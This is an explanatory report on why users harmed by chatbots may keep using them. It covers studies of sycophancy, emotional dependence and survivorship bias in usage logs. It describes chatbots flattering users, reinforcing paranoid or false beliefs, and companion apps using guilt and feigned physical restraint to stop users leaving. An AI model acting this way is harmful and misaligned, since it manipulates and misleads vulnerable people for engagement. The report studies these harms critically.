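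The chatbots also differ. Atena and the Hong Kong chatbot offered a fixed course of lessons, and users chose their replies from a list. ChatGPT and Replika will talk about almost anything at any hour, for as long as the user wants. A distressed person could give up on a breathing exercise and then spend the night talking to a companion. A study of the exercise would count that person as having left, even though their total chatbot use had gone up.

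### Emotional use and later problems

How much people use a chatbot may matter less than what they use it for. For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 American adults in August 2024 and again a year later. They studied problematic use, which they define as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

People who were more motivated to use AI in 2024, whatever their reasons, reported more problematic use in 2025. In the researchers' analysis, using AI for emotional purposes, such as managing feelings, accounted for about 60% of this link, while how often people used it accounted for about 18%. The pattern held even for practical motives, such as learning or finding information. Someone who starts using a chatbot for work could therefore be at risk if they later come to rely on it for comfort.

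The percentages are rough. The researchers measured emotional purposes, frequency and problematic use at the same time, in 2025, so it is unclear whether people turned to a chatbot for comfort and then lost control of their use, or lost control first. Some of the link may also come from how the researchers defined problematic use. They adapted their questions from a scale that counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness as one sign of it, which is close to what they meant by an emotional purpose.

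The study provides weak evidence about who is prone to problematic use. Nine personal characteristics, including loneliness, impulsivity and having a mental-health condition, together explained 14% of the variation in problematic use. Only age had a clear effect, with older people reporting more problems. The researchers call this result inconclusive because 114 people are too few to detect small effects.

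Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, so there were also few serious problems to explain. Some of the most vulnerable people may have been missing, since 35 of the original 149 did not complete the second survey. Of those 35, 74% had reported a mental-health condition at the start, compared with 47% of those who completed it. It is unclear whether the 35 were doing worse or better than the others by then, or whether they were still using chatbots.

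### Does distress lead to use, or use to distress?

The link between heavy chatbot use and poor well-being could arise because distressed people use chatbots more, because use makes people distressed, or because each leads to more of the other.

These explanations have different implications for whether harm is self-limiting. If distress leads to use but use does no damage, the heaviest users are vulnerable but not harmed, and their staying is not a problem. If use causes distress, some of the heaviest users have been harmed and have not quit. If distress and use each increase the other, harm would bring people back more often instead of leading them to quit.

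There is some evidence that distress affects how people use chatbots. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Distress may also lead people to start using chatbots, which would explain why so many of the people who signed up for the chatbot Clare were already lonely or anxious.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* gives less support to the idea that loneliness leads to problematic use. In its year-long survey, loneliness in 2024 had a correlation of only 0.03 with problematic use in 2025, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Loneliness in 2025 did correlate with problematic use that year, at 0.29. Problematic use may have made people lonelier, or something else during the year, such as losing a job, may have led to both. The survey can't rule out a weak effect of earlier loneliness, because with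 114 people, a true correlation of about 0.2 could still produce a result as low as 0.03.

Experiments can better show whether use causes distress, because the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. The 114 people in the survey had all taken part in a 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues. In it, 89 people had to spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks using a chatbot for things like talking through personal struggles and building an emotional connection with it. The other 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would.

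Participants told to use the chatbot became more attached to it, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence over the five weeks. A year later, the two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, dependence or problematic use. The chatbot group was somewhat lonelier, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

This is evidence against large and lasting harm from a few weeks of moderate emotional use. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects because only 69 and 45 people remained in the two groups, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than half a standard deviation. The comparison group was also free to use chatbots. Ten minutes of use a day on a researcher's instructions may affect people differently from hours of use they choose when unhappy.

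Distress and use could also reinforce each other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites Yuan and colleagues, who found that people often turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and that continued use could leave them more disconnected from people offline. Fang and colleagues describe a similar cycle on social media, where lonely people spend more time comparing themselves with others and feel lonelier as a result. This third explanation fits the findings about ChatGPT's heaviest users, but so do the other two.

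Researchers could test whether chatbot use causes distress or results from it by measuring both in the same people every week, to see which tends to rise first. They could also pay heavy users to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media users. If people felt better after cutting down, the chatbot had probably been making them worse. Researchers would still have to follow heavy users without intervening to learn whether people harmed by a chatbot eventually quit on their own.

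### What would people have done without a chatbot?

Watching how users feel over time cannot show whether a chatbot has harmed them, because their feelings might have changed anyway.

In the Hong Kong trial by Tong and colleagues, participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 10. Between the start and the final follow-up, the average rose from 5.04 to 5.65 in the chatbot group and from 4.61 to 5.65 in the waiting-list group, which didn't have the chatbot. Something other than the chatbot was probably making people lonelier, or changing how they answered. If the trial had included only the chatbot group, the chatbot would have looked harmful.

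The same problem can make a chatbot look more helpful than it is. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it, and on most days they were also less lonely than a control group, which suggests a real short-term benefit. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because people found the researchers' daily check-ins caring, so the chatbot did not cause all of the improvement.

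Those results include only people who completed all seven days, so they leave out anyone who disliked the chatbot enough to give up. A week may also be too short to reveal dependence, since *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form.

Some vulnerable people have very little help available apart from a chatbot. In Hong Kong, people whose condition is fairly stable can wait up to 100 weeks for a public psychiatric clinic, according to Tong and colleagues. A chatbot could help in the meantime. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a language-model chatbot designed for therapy than on a waiting list. If a chatbot helps someone in this position, it is good that they keep using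 it, even though they might look dependent in a usage log.

For others, the alternative is time with friends and family. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial socialised less by the end of the month, which could mean ChatGPT had begun to replace time with other people. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so holidays or the time of year could also explain the change, as Fang and colleagues point out.

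## Why would a harmed user keep using a chatbot?

Quitting takes several steps, and a harmed user may not complete them all. Some users never notice the harm. Others notice it but stay because they enjoy the chatbot's agreement, miss the chatbot when they are away from it, or have nobody else to talk to. Several of these reasons can apply to the same person. The evidence ranges from large randomised experiments to a handful of interviews, and almost none of the studies follow harmed users until they quit.

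### A false belief can feel like an insight

Someone who adopts a false belief with a chatbot's encouragement may feel that they finally understand something. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes psychiatrists and AI researchers, describes a loop through which such a belief could grow.

Suppose a user says they suspect their colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot, whose training rewarded agreement because people rate it highly, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The reply is fluent and confident, so the user takes it as independent confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly. A chatbot's replies depend on the earlier conversation, so the firmer message makes the next reply more likely to agree. After many rounds, the user is much more certain without any new evidence.

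Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be strongest in people with some mental-health conditions. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Isolated people also have fewer friends or relatives who might disagree with them.

The researchers tested this idea by simulating conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with a set level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

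This shows that a model can drift towards a user's suspicions, but not that a person would follow it. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The researchers still call many aspects of their account speculative, and they don't know how common the loop is.

Their title borrows a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In the classic case, a person with psychosis passes the delusion to someone close to them who does not have psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot is not insane, which makes the comparison more figurative than accurate, and that nobody knows the diagnosis in most reported cases. The missing diagnoses matter more than the term, because mania can begin without a chatbot, and the chatbot may then have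 fed an episode already under way. Whether the chatbot started the episode or fed it, the person would see no reason to leave.

Milder versions of the problem may affect people with no illness. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people more overconfident and their attitudes more extreme, for at least a week. People were also much worse at spotting a chatbot's bias when it favoured their own views. That would help explain the signs in Claude conversations that users can adopt false beliefs without realising it.

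### Agreement is pleasant

People may also return to a chatbot because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

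They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

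On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version were about one point more sure that they had been in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. In the imagined disputes, 50% of participants who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

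The same replies that misled people also made them want to come back. Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery, since they called the agreeable version objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The effects held across differences in personality, age and experience with AI, so they do not depend on the user being vulnerable.

The 13% figure has three limitations. It measures what people said they would do when asked just after a single conversation. The critical version had instructions to disapprove, and there was no neutral version to compare it with, so some of the gap may come from people disliking a chatbot that scolds them. The results are also averages, so they don't show that the people whose judgement suffered most were the most eager to return.

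Cheng and colleagues also kept the harm modest by choosing fairly low-stakes conflicts, to avoid upsetting anyone. Someone who doesn't apologise to a friend may lose the friend, but the experiments ended before that could happen.

### Wanting can outlast enjoyment

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction people can keep wanting a thing they enjoy less and less. Pleasure usually fades, which Sotala expected to protect people by ending their infatuation with a chatbot, but they may still want to use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge in ordinary users of a friendly chatbot.

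The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can alter. They found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied attempts to build a relationship with the user by showing a personality, claiming experiences, and confiding in them. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They produced five versions of the model by varying the amount added or subtracted.

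The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of the five. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

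People liked the warm versions less over time, as Sotala would have predicted. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had also come to like the cold versions more.

Participants' desire to talk to the chatbot did not fade. Each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month in every group, fastest with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version also scored about 6 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

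After a month of conversations, participants could take a little extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own ratings changed.

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
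|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

For the people in the last row, fading enjoyment would not lead to quitting. The warm versions made this pattern somewhat more common, adding one case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Most people who showed it with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. The effect was stronger when a warm version was combined with emotional topics, with one extra case for every 11 people.

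Separation distress rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of the 23% may just have been sorry the study was ending. The researchers also set the timetable, so participants never had to decide whether to come back the next day. The only evidence of what they wanted comes from their ratings, their stated intentions and one goodbye.

In the trial, the warm chatbots had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but no worse than people who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues therefore found that people increasingly wanted to use chatbots that did them no measurable good. The same growing desire could keep someone using a chatbot that was harming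 them.

However, a very affectionate chatbot may drive people away. Attachment and enjoyment both peaked with the moderately warm version rather than the warmest. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

### Some chatbots make it awkward to leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in long ones.

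They then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. On the five most commercial apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None of the replies did this on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without such tactics. The researchers think the other apps' replies serve a business that earns more when people stay, but counting replies cannot show whether anyone designed them for that purpose.

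One experiment tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person got either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could leave at once or stay up to ten minutes longer. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

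| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

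People stayed longer for reasons other than enjoyment. Those who got the hint were curious, while those who got the pushier replies were often annoyed and wrote back to object. Many stayed polite. Of 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

The needy and coercive replies could therefore backfire, because they made people want to quit the app altogether. The hint kept people talking longest and did not raise their intention to quit. A company that chose whichever reply lengthened conversations most would end up using the hint, which users don't resent.

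But even the hint added only 82 seconds. The participants had just met the chatbot, and nobody checked whether they would have returned the next day. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps eventually lose many of their users, so delaying a goodbye is clearly not enough to keep most people for good. The delay may matter more for someone who is already attached and tries to leave every night.

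General-purpose chatbots can have a milder version of the same habit. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used such chatbots for emotional support, and some also kept a four-week diary and joined group discussions. Several complained that the chatbot ended every reply with another question. When one told it to stop asking, it replied that it would, so the chatbot still sent the last message.

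### When there is nobody else to talk to

Most of these participants had turned to a chatbot because other help was too expensive, unavailable or embarrassing. One had looked into therapy at $200 a session and found that even a discounted online service cost too much. Another had moved to the United States and struggled to find a therapist there. Others had friends but didn't want to tire them out with the same problems. A remote worker with few daily contacts used Claude as a "pseudo friend".

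Many of these users knew the risks of dependency, flattery and lost privacy, and talked about them, but kept using the chatbot because it was the only support they could get at that hour or price. Vecchione and colleagues argue that warnings will not change much in such cases because these users lack other options.

Some of them, like the people on Hong Kong's waiting lists, may be better off with a chatbot than with no help. The harder case is someone who had other people to talk to and gradually stopped talking to them.

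Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people who used a sycophantic chatbot over time became less satisfied with real social contact and turned to the chatbot for advice in place of friends and family. Friends get tired, disagree and have problems of their own, so spending time with them may feel like more effort after weeks with a chatbot that does none of this. Quitting would then become harder the longer a person used the chatbot, because they would have less to go back to.

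The interviews better support the idea that help was missing from the start. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in the support they already had from other people, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable. But the researchers recruited only people who were using a chatbot for emotional support at least once a week, and excluded anyone in acute distress, so they missed people who had already quit and some of those who might have been worst affected.

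### Cutting back and returning

Quitting does little to limit harm if the person soon comes back. In the earlier example, 1,000 new users were harmed each month and half of all harmed users quit each month, which left 2,000 people exposed. If half of those who quit later return, only a quarter of users leave for good each month, and the number exposed settles at 4,000. These rates are made up. The evidence on real relapses is a few personal accounts, which don't show how often people return.

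One of the 18 participants in the American interviews had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT and often talked to it for hours, though he knew it was software. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and came to think of his use as an addiction. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he still wanted a companion and tried to rebuild it on another company's chatbot, but the new version seemed to him like a copy of a copy.

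Reddit users give similar accounts. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large ChatGPT forum for discussions of flattery and related behaviour between July and December 2025, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. One person who had talked to AI out of loneliness resolved never to use it as a companion again, but was still "trying" to stop being taken in by it. Another, who had health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more, which kept the anxiety going. That user blamed the chatbot for the harm but apparently had not quit.

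It can be hard to quit a chatbot that is also useful for other things. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, most people who had sought companionship or emotional support from AI in the past year had used a general-purpose assistant. Participants in the American interviews often started with work or study and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One realised this only when a conversation upset them. Someone who gives up late-night talks with ChatGPT but still needs it for work has the same chat window in front of them all day.

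### Does staying require addiction?

Users often call their own habit an addiction, but researchers disagree about whether the word fits. A 2026 review of 12 studies found no proof that people form true attachments to chatbots or that there is a distinct behavioural addiction to them. Some signs do resemble addiction, such as the participant's feeling of withdrawal and, in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. But Kirk and colleagues note that a larger dose of a drug usually makes people more dependent, whereas their warmest chatbot put people off. They also did not observe people carrying on despite serious damage, which is part of severe addiction.

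Part of the dispute over chatbot addiction is about how to define it. If turning to a chatbot for comfort counts as a symptom, many people will seem addicted, including some who benefit from it. If addiction requires that someone has repeatedly failed to stop and is losing their job or relationships, far fewer people will qualify, and short studies of the general public will find hardly any.

A harmed user can keep using a chatbot without being addicted by either definition. Someone who believes its praise of a hopeless business plan could quit without any craving, but sees no reason to. Someone who can't afford a therapist may have weighed the risks and decided that the chatbot is the best help available. Someone who habitually asks it about every quarrel may never have considered quitting. If such people don't quit, that is enough to keep the harm from limiting itself.

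What would help depends on why the person keeps using the chatbot. A person with a compulsion may need support to quit, while a person with a false belief needs a reason to doubt it. Neither would do much for someone who has nobody else to talk to. Because addiction is only one of these reasons, a company could find few addicted users and still have many harmed ones.

### What makes people pull back

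Some users notice that something is wrong and change what they do. In the posts that Noshin and colleagues studied, people became suspicious when the chatbot called every question "brilliant" or reversed its answer as soon as they objected. Some tested it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately gave it weak business ideas, and it approved of them all. Others asked a rival chatbot the same question or looked up the answer elsewhere.

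These users responded in different ways. About 8% of the discussion was about instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. Some people learned to skip the compliments. Others moved to a competitor, as Sotala had expected, and a few stopped discussing personal matters with AI and used it only for practical tasks. A count of departures would miss this last group, because they ended the use that worried them but kept using the product.

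Others liked the agreement and defended it. By a rough count of emotional words, 10% of the discussion was positive about this behaviour and 9.5% was negative. Some of the people who valued it were dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health, and a few credited it with saving their lives. They may be right about their own cases, but false reassurance could also matter most for people in their position. Because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, their sample contains many more people who had noticed it than a typical group of users would.

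Users who see a reason to distrust a chatbot are not always protected from its influence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but the reply swayed their judgement just as much. Several participants in the American interviews had told their chatbots not to flatter them and found that they had to keep correcting them. Making that effort is hardest when people are upset.

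People can also come out of much more serious episodes. Many of the people in Moore and colleagues' study came from a support group, so they or their families had recognised what was happening. Individual accounts give some idea of what can end a false belief. One Reddit user was certain that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept saying so. When other people began to point out that the chatbot was built to please, the user lost that certainty and abandoned the project, no longer sure what was real. An interview participant whose distress had escalated during a long exchange with a chatbot felt better after discussing it with a human therapist. Another read about companion apps' manipulative goodbyes and began to use those apps less.

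In each of these cases, the correction came from outside the conversation. A person who has drifted away from friends, can't get a therapist and asks only one chatbot is less likely to encounter such a correction. If these cases are typical, the users with the most to gain from quitting may be the least likely to find a reason to quit.

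## How does unequal quitting distort usage logs and return rates?

Providers usually assess how their users are doing by looking at current users. This sample is misleading if harmed users quit faster or more slowly than everyone else. Statisticians call this informative dropout, meaning dropout that depends on the outcome being measured. The resulting mistake of judging a product only by the people who stayed is called survivorship bias.

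Dropout usually hides the harm done by a drug or a headset because the people who suffered have stopped using it. With a chatbot, the unharmed users could also be the ones who quit, leaving a log full of harmed users whose heavy use looks like satisfaction.

### A model with two groups

Suppose a group starts with N people, a fraction q of those remaining quit each month, and each person sends m messages a day. After t months the group sends

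N × (1 − q)^t × m

messages a day. Now take 1,000 people who start using a chatbot on the same day. It harms 100 of them and does not harm the other 900. Each month 10% of the unharmed users quit, and those who stay send 10 messages a day. The table gives two possibilities for the harmed users. All the numbers are invented.

| After six months | Harmed users leave (q = 40%, m = 5) | Harmed users stay (q = 5%, m = 40) |
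|---|---|---|
| Unharmed users left | 478 | 478 |
| Harmed users left | 5 | 74 |
| Harmed share of users | 1% | 13% |
| Harmed share of messages | 0.5% | 38% |

In both cases, the chatbot harmed 10% of the people who tried it. If the harmed users leave, someone who reads 1,000 random messages from the sixth month will find about five from harmed users and may conclude that the chatbot rarely hurts anyone. Quitting protects 95 people from further harm, but it also removes most of the evidence of harm from the current log.

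If the harmed users stay, the same reader will find about 380 of their messages. That is plenty of evidence, but a company that measures engagement would count these people among its best customers. This chatbot has 14% more users after six months than the one that loses its harmed users, and it gets 61% more messages. If the two were versions of one product, a company that chose by either number would release the one that harmed users keep using.

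Most of that 38% comes from the harmed group's heavy use rather than its slower quitting. The group already sent 31% of the messages on the first day, and slower quitting added only seven percentage points over six months. Fast quitting changes a log much more quickly. In the first case, the ratio of harmed to unharmed users falls by a third every month.

The log of all six months is less misleading than the log of the last month alone. If the company has kept everything, the full log includes all 1,000 people, even the 95 who left, although the harmed group sent only 2–3% of the messages. But it doesn't show that those 95 were harmed. They may just look like people who tried the chatbot for a few weeks.

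A real chatbot could have some harmed users who cut back and others who keep using it heavily. Distressed people tended to use the mental-health chatbot Clare less over time, while some people in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations exchanged tens of thousands of messages. A log that included both groups would contain far more messages from the heavy users.

### New users and short tests

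Most chatbots also gain users every month. If 900 unharmed and 100 harmed users join each month, each group's size settles at its monthly arrivals divided by its monthly quitting rate, which gives 9,000 unharmed users. If harmed users leave quickly, there are 250 of them, who make up 2.7% of users and send 1.4% of messages. If they stay, there are 2,000, who make up 18% of users and send 47% of messages.

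The larger group takes years to build up. After one year, the chatbot has only about 920 of its eventual 2,000 harmed users. If a company studies its users in the first year and finds a tolerable number harmed, that number could grow too high by the third year, even if the chatbot does not change.

A similar delay can distort A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version of a product to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models such tests for systems that recommend things like films or restaurants. In the model, new users arrive in each period, and existing users are more likely to leave when the recommendations suit them badly.

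In one of Ma's simulations, a new algorithm made recommendations much better for people the old one had served badly, and slightly worse for people it had served well. Average quality rose at once, and the number of users grew for two periods, so a company that tested the algorithm for one period would have adopted it. But three-quarters of the existing users had been well served, and they gradually left. From about the seventh period the system had fewer users than before the change, and it never recovered.

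Ma models how well recommendations suit people, not whether they cause harm. For chatbot tests, the model implies that the participants are people who kept using the old version, so the test misses the reactions of anyone that version drove away. A two-week test would miss harm that takes a year to develop. Ma also points out that developers train each new algorithm on data from users of the old one, but leaves the consequences to later research.

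### When the worst-harmed users disappear

People can also stop using a chatbot because something terrible has happened to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Journalists found these cases, so the count doesn't show how common such crises are, and the conversations may not have caused all of them.

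Users who die stop sending messages, and users in hospital may send none for weeks. Login records don't distinguish either group from users who got bored. Suppose that in the second version of the example, 1% of the harmed users die or enter hospital permanently each month, in addition to the 5% who quit. (This rate is also invented, and is deliberately extreme.) After six months the company has 453 inactive accounts. About 422 belong to unharmed people who quit, 26 to harmed people who quit, and five to harmed people who died or entered hospital.

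69 harmed users are still sending 40 messages a day. A researcher who studied only current users would find plenty of moderate harm but none of the most severe harm. Studies of long-term drug users have the same weakness.

If a patient leaves hospital and opens the chatbot again after a month, the company will count them as a returning user, which is normally considered a good sign.

The text of users' final conversations might reveal more than their login times. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were searching in early 2025 for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. The company has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm. But the text doesn't show what happened after the last message. A person who writes about suicide and then stops using the chatbot may have died, found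 help, deleted the app or moved to a competitor.

One of OpenAI's first warnings came from users who had not quit. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The users were not complaining, but their emails were so enthusiastic that the company realized something was wrong when it read them.

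### Counting users and counting messages

The share of users who may be in trouble can be several times the share of messages that show signs of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave both shares for three types of problem.

| Possible sign of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
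| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

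Someone might read the message figure for psychosis or mania and conclude that the people concerned account for one message in 10,000. That would be a mistake, because a person in a manic episode also asks for recipes and help with emails. The figures are related as follows:

flagged share of messages = flagged share of users × k × s

Here k is the ratio of a flagged user's message count to the average user's, and s is the fraction of the flagged user's messages that show signs of the problem. For psychosis or mania, 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages are flagged, so k × s is about one-seventh. If flagged users send as many messages as the average user, about 14% of their messages show signs. If they send ten times as many, only 1.4% do, but they account for 0.7% of all ChatGPT messages, 70 times the share of messages flagged.

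OpenAI did not publish k, so nobody outside the company can tell whether these people are light users or among the heaviest, which is the difference between the two columns in the first table. The calculation is also rough because 0.01% is a rounded figure.

Some people in trouble may send no message that looks worrying on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains that signs of risk can be spread across several messages, or across separate conversations that each seem harmless. The company now has a model write short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence. The announcement gave no new estimates of how many users are affected.

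The October figures are uncertain even as counts of people. OpenAI notes that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than ill ones. If one person in a group of 10,000 is ill, a test that catches that person but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 11 people, ten of them healthy. A detector can also miss people, and some mental-health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They pointed to research suggesting that 5–15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. That figure counts vulnerable people, most of whom may never come to harm.

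The estimates also don't show how ChatGPT affected anyone. Some of the 560,000 would have been psychotic or manic without it, and may have been better off having it to talk to. The figures also cover only people who were active in a given week. If a new version of ChatGPT drove distressed users away, the share of users in distress would fall, even if none of those who left felt any better. The share could also fall because the new version had helped them. Later figures may also not be comparable with these because OpenAI's detection methods keep changing, as the company warns.

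### The case for return rates

If heavy use can be a bad sign, a company needs another way to tell whether people benefit. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, noting that less time in the product often means it worked. But the company does track how regularly people return, and treats this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

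A serious argument for this view comes from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), which models a person with conflicting preferences about an online platform. The person's impulsive side, called system 1, wants to watch one more video, while the forward-looking side, system 2, knows how the person would really like to spend the evening. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the person's true ones.

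Each item on the platform is worth v to system 2 on average, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item there is a probability c that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks system 1, and then the person carries on regardless. The researchers call p the content's moreishness. On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − c) items. System 1 then adds another p/(1 − p), which are worth nothing to system 2 and use up time worth W each. This gives

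expected benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − c) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − c) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.6 and c is 0.8, so system 2 wants five items. The table uses these invented values to show what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Total items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
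| 0.8 | 4 if the person visited | 0, because they stay away | −1 if they visited |

A company that tracked only the length of visits would see them grow steadily to eight items. Then the person would quit without warning, or go "cold turkey", as the researchers put it. In this example, visits are longest when the person no longer gains anything from them.

Visits can also be long because the content is slow. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot that took ten messages to answer a simple question would similarly look engaging.

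In this model, returning is better evidence of benefit than staying, because system 2 alone decides whether to visit and chooses to visit only if it expects to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies look at how many people use a platform as well as how long they stay. People with better things to do will leave first, so longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign.

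But people also return on impulse, as anyone knows who has opened an app without deciding to. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, allow for this. In their model, every visit makes another visit more likely for a while. A past visit raises the rate of new visits, x days later, by

a₁b₁e^(−b₁x) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂x)

The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the pull of real value. Each a is the average number of further visits the pull triggers directly, and each b is how fast the pull fades. By assumption, b₁ is larger than b₂, so the impulsive pull fades faster. If the impulsive pull halves every day and the pull of value halves every week, someone who comes back after two weeks is probably coming back for the value.

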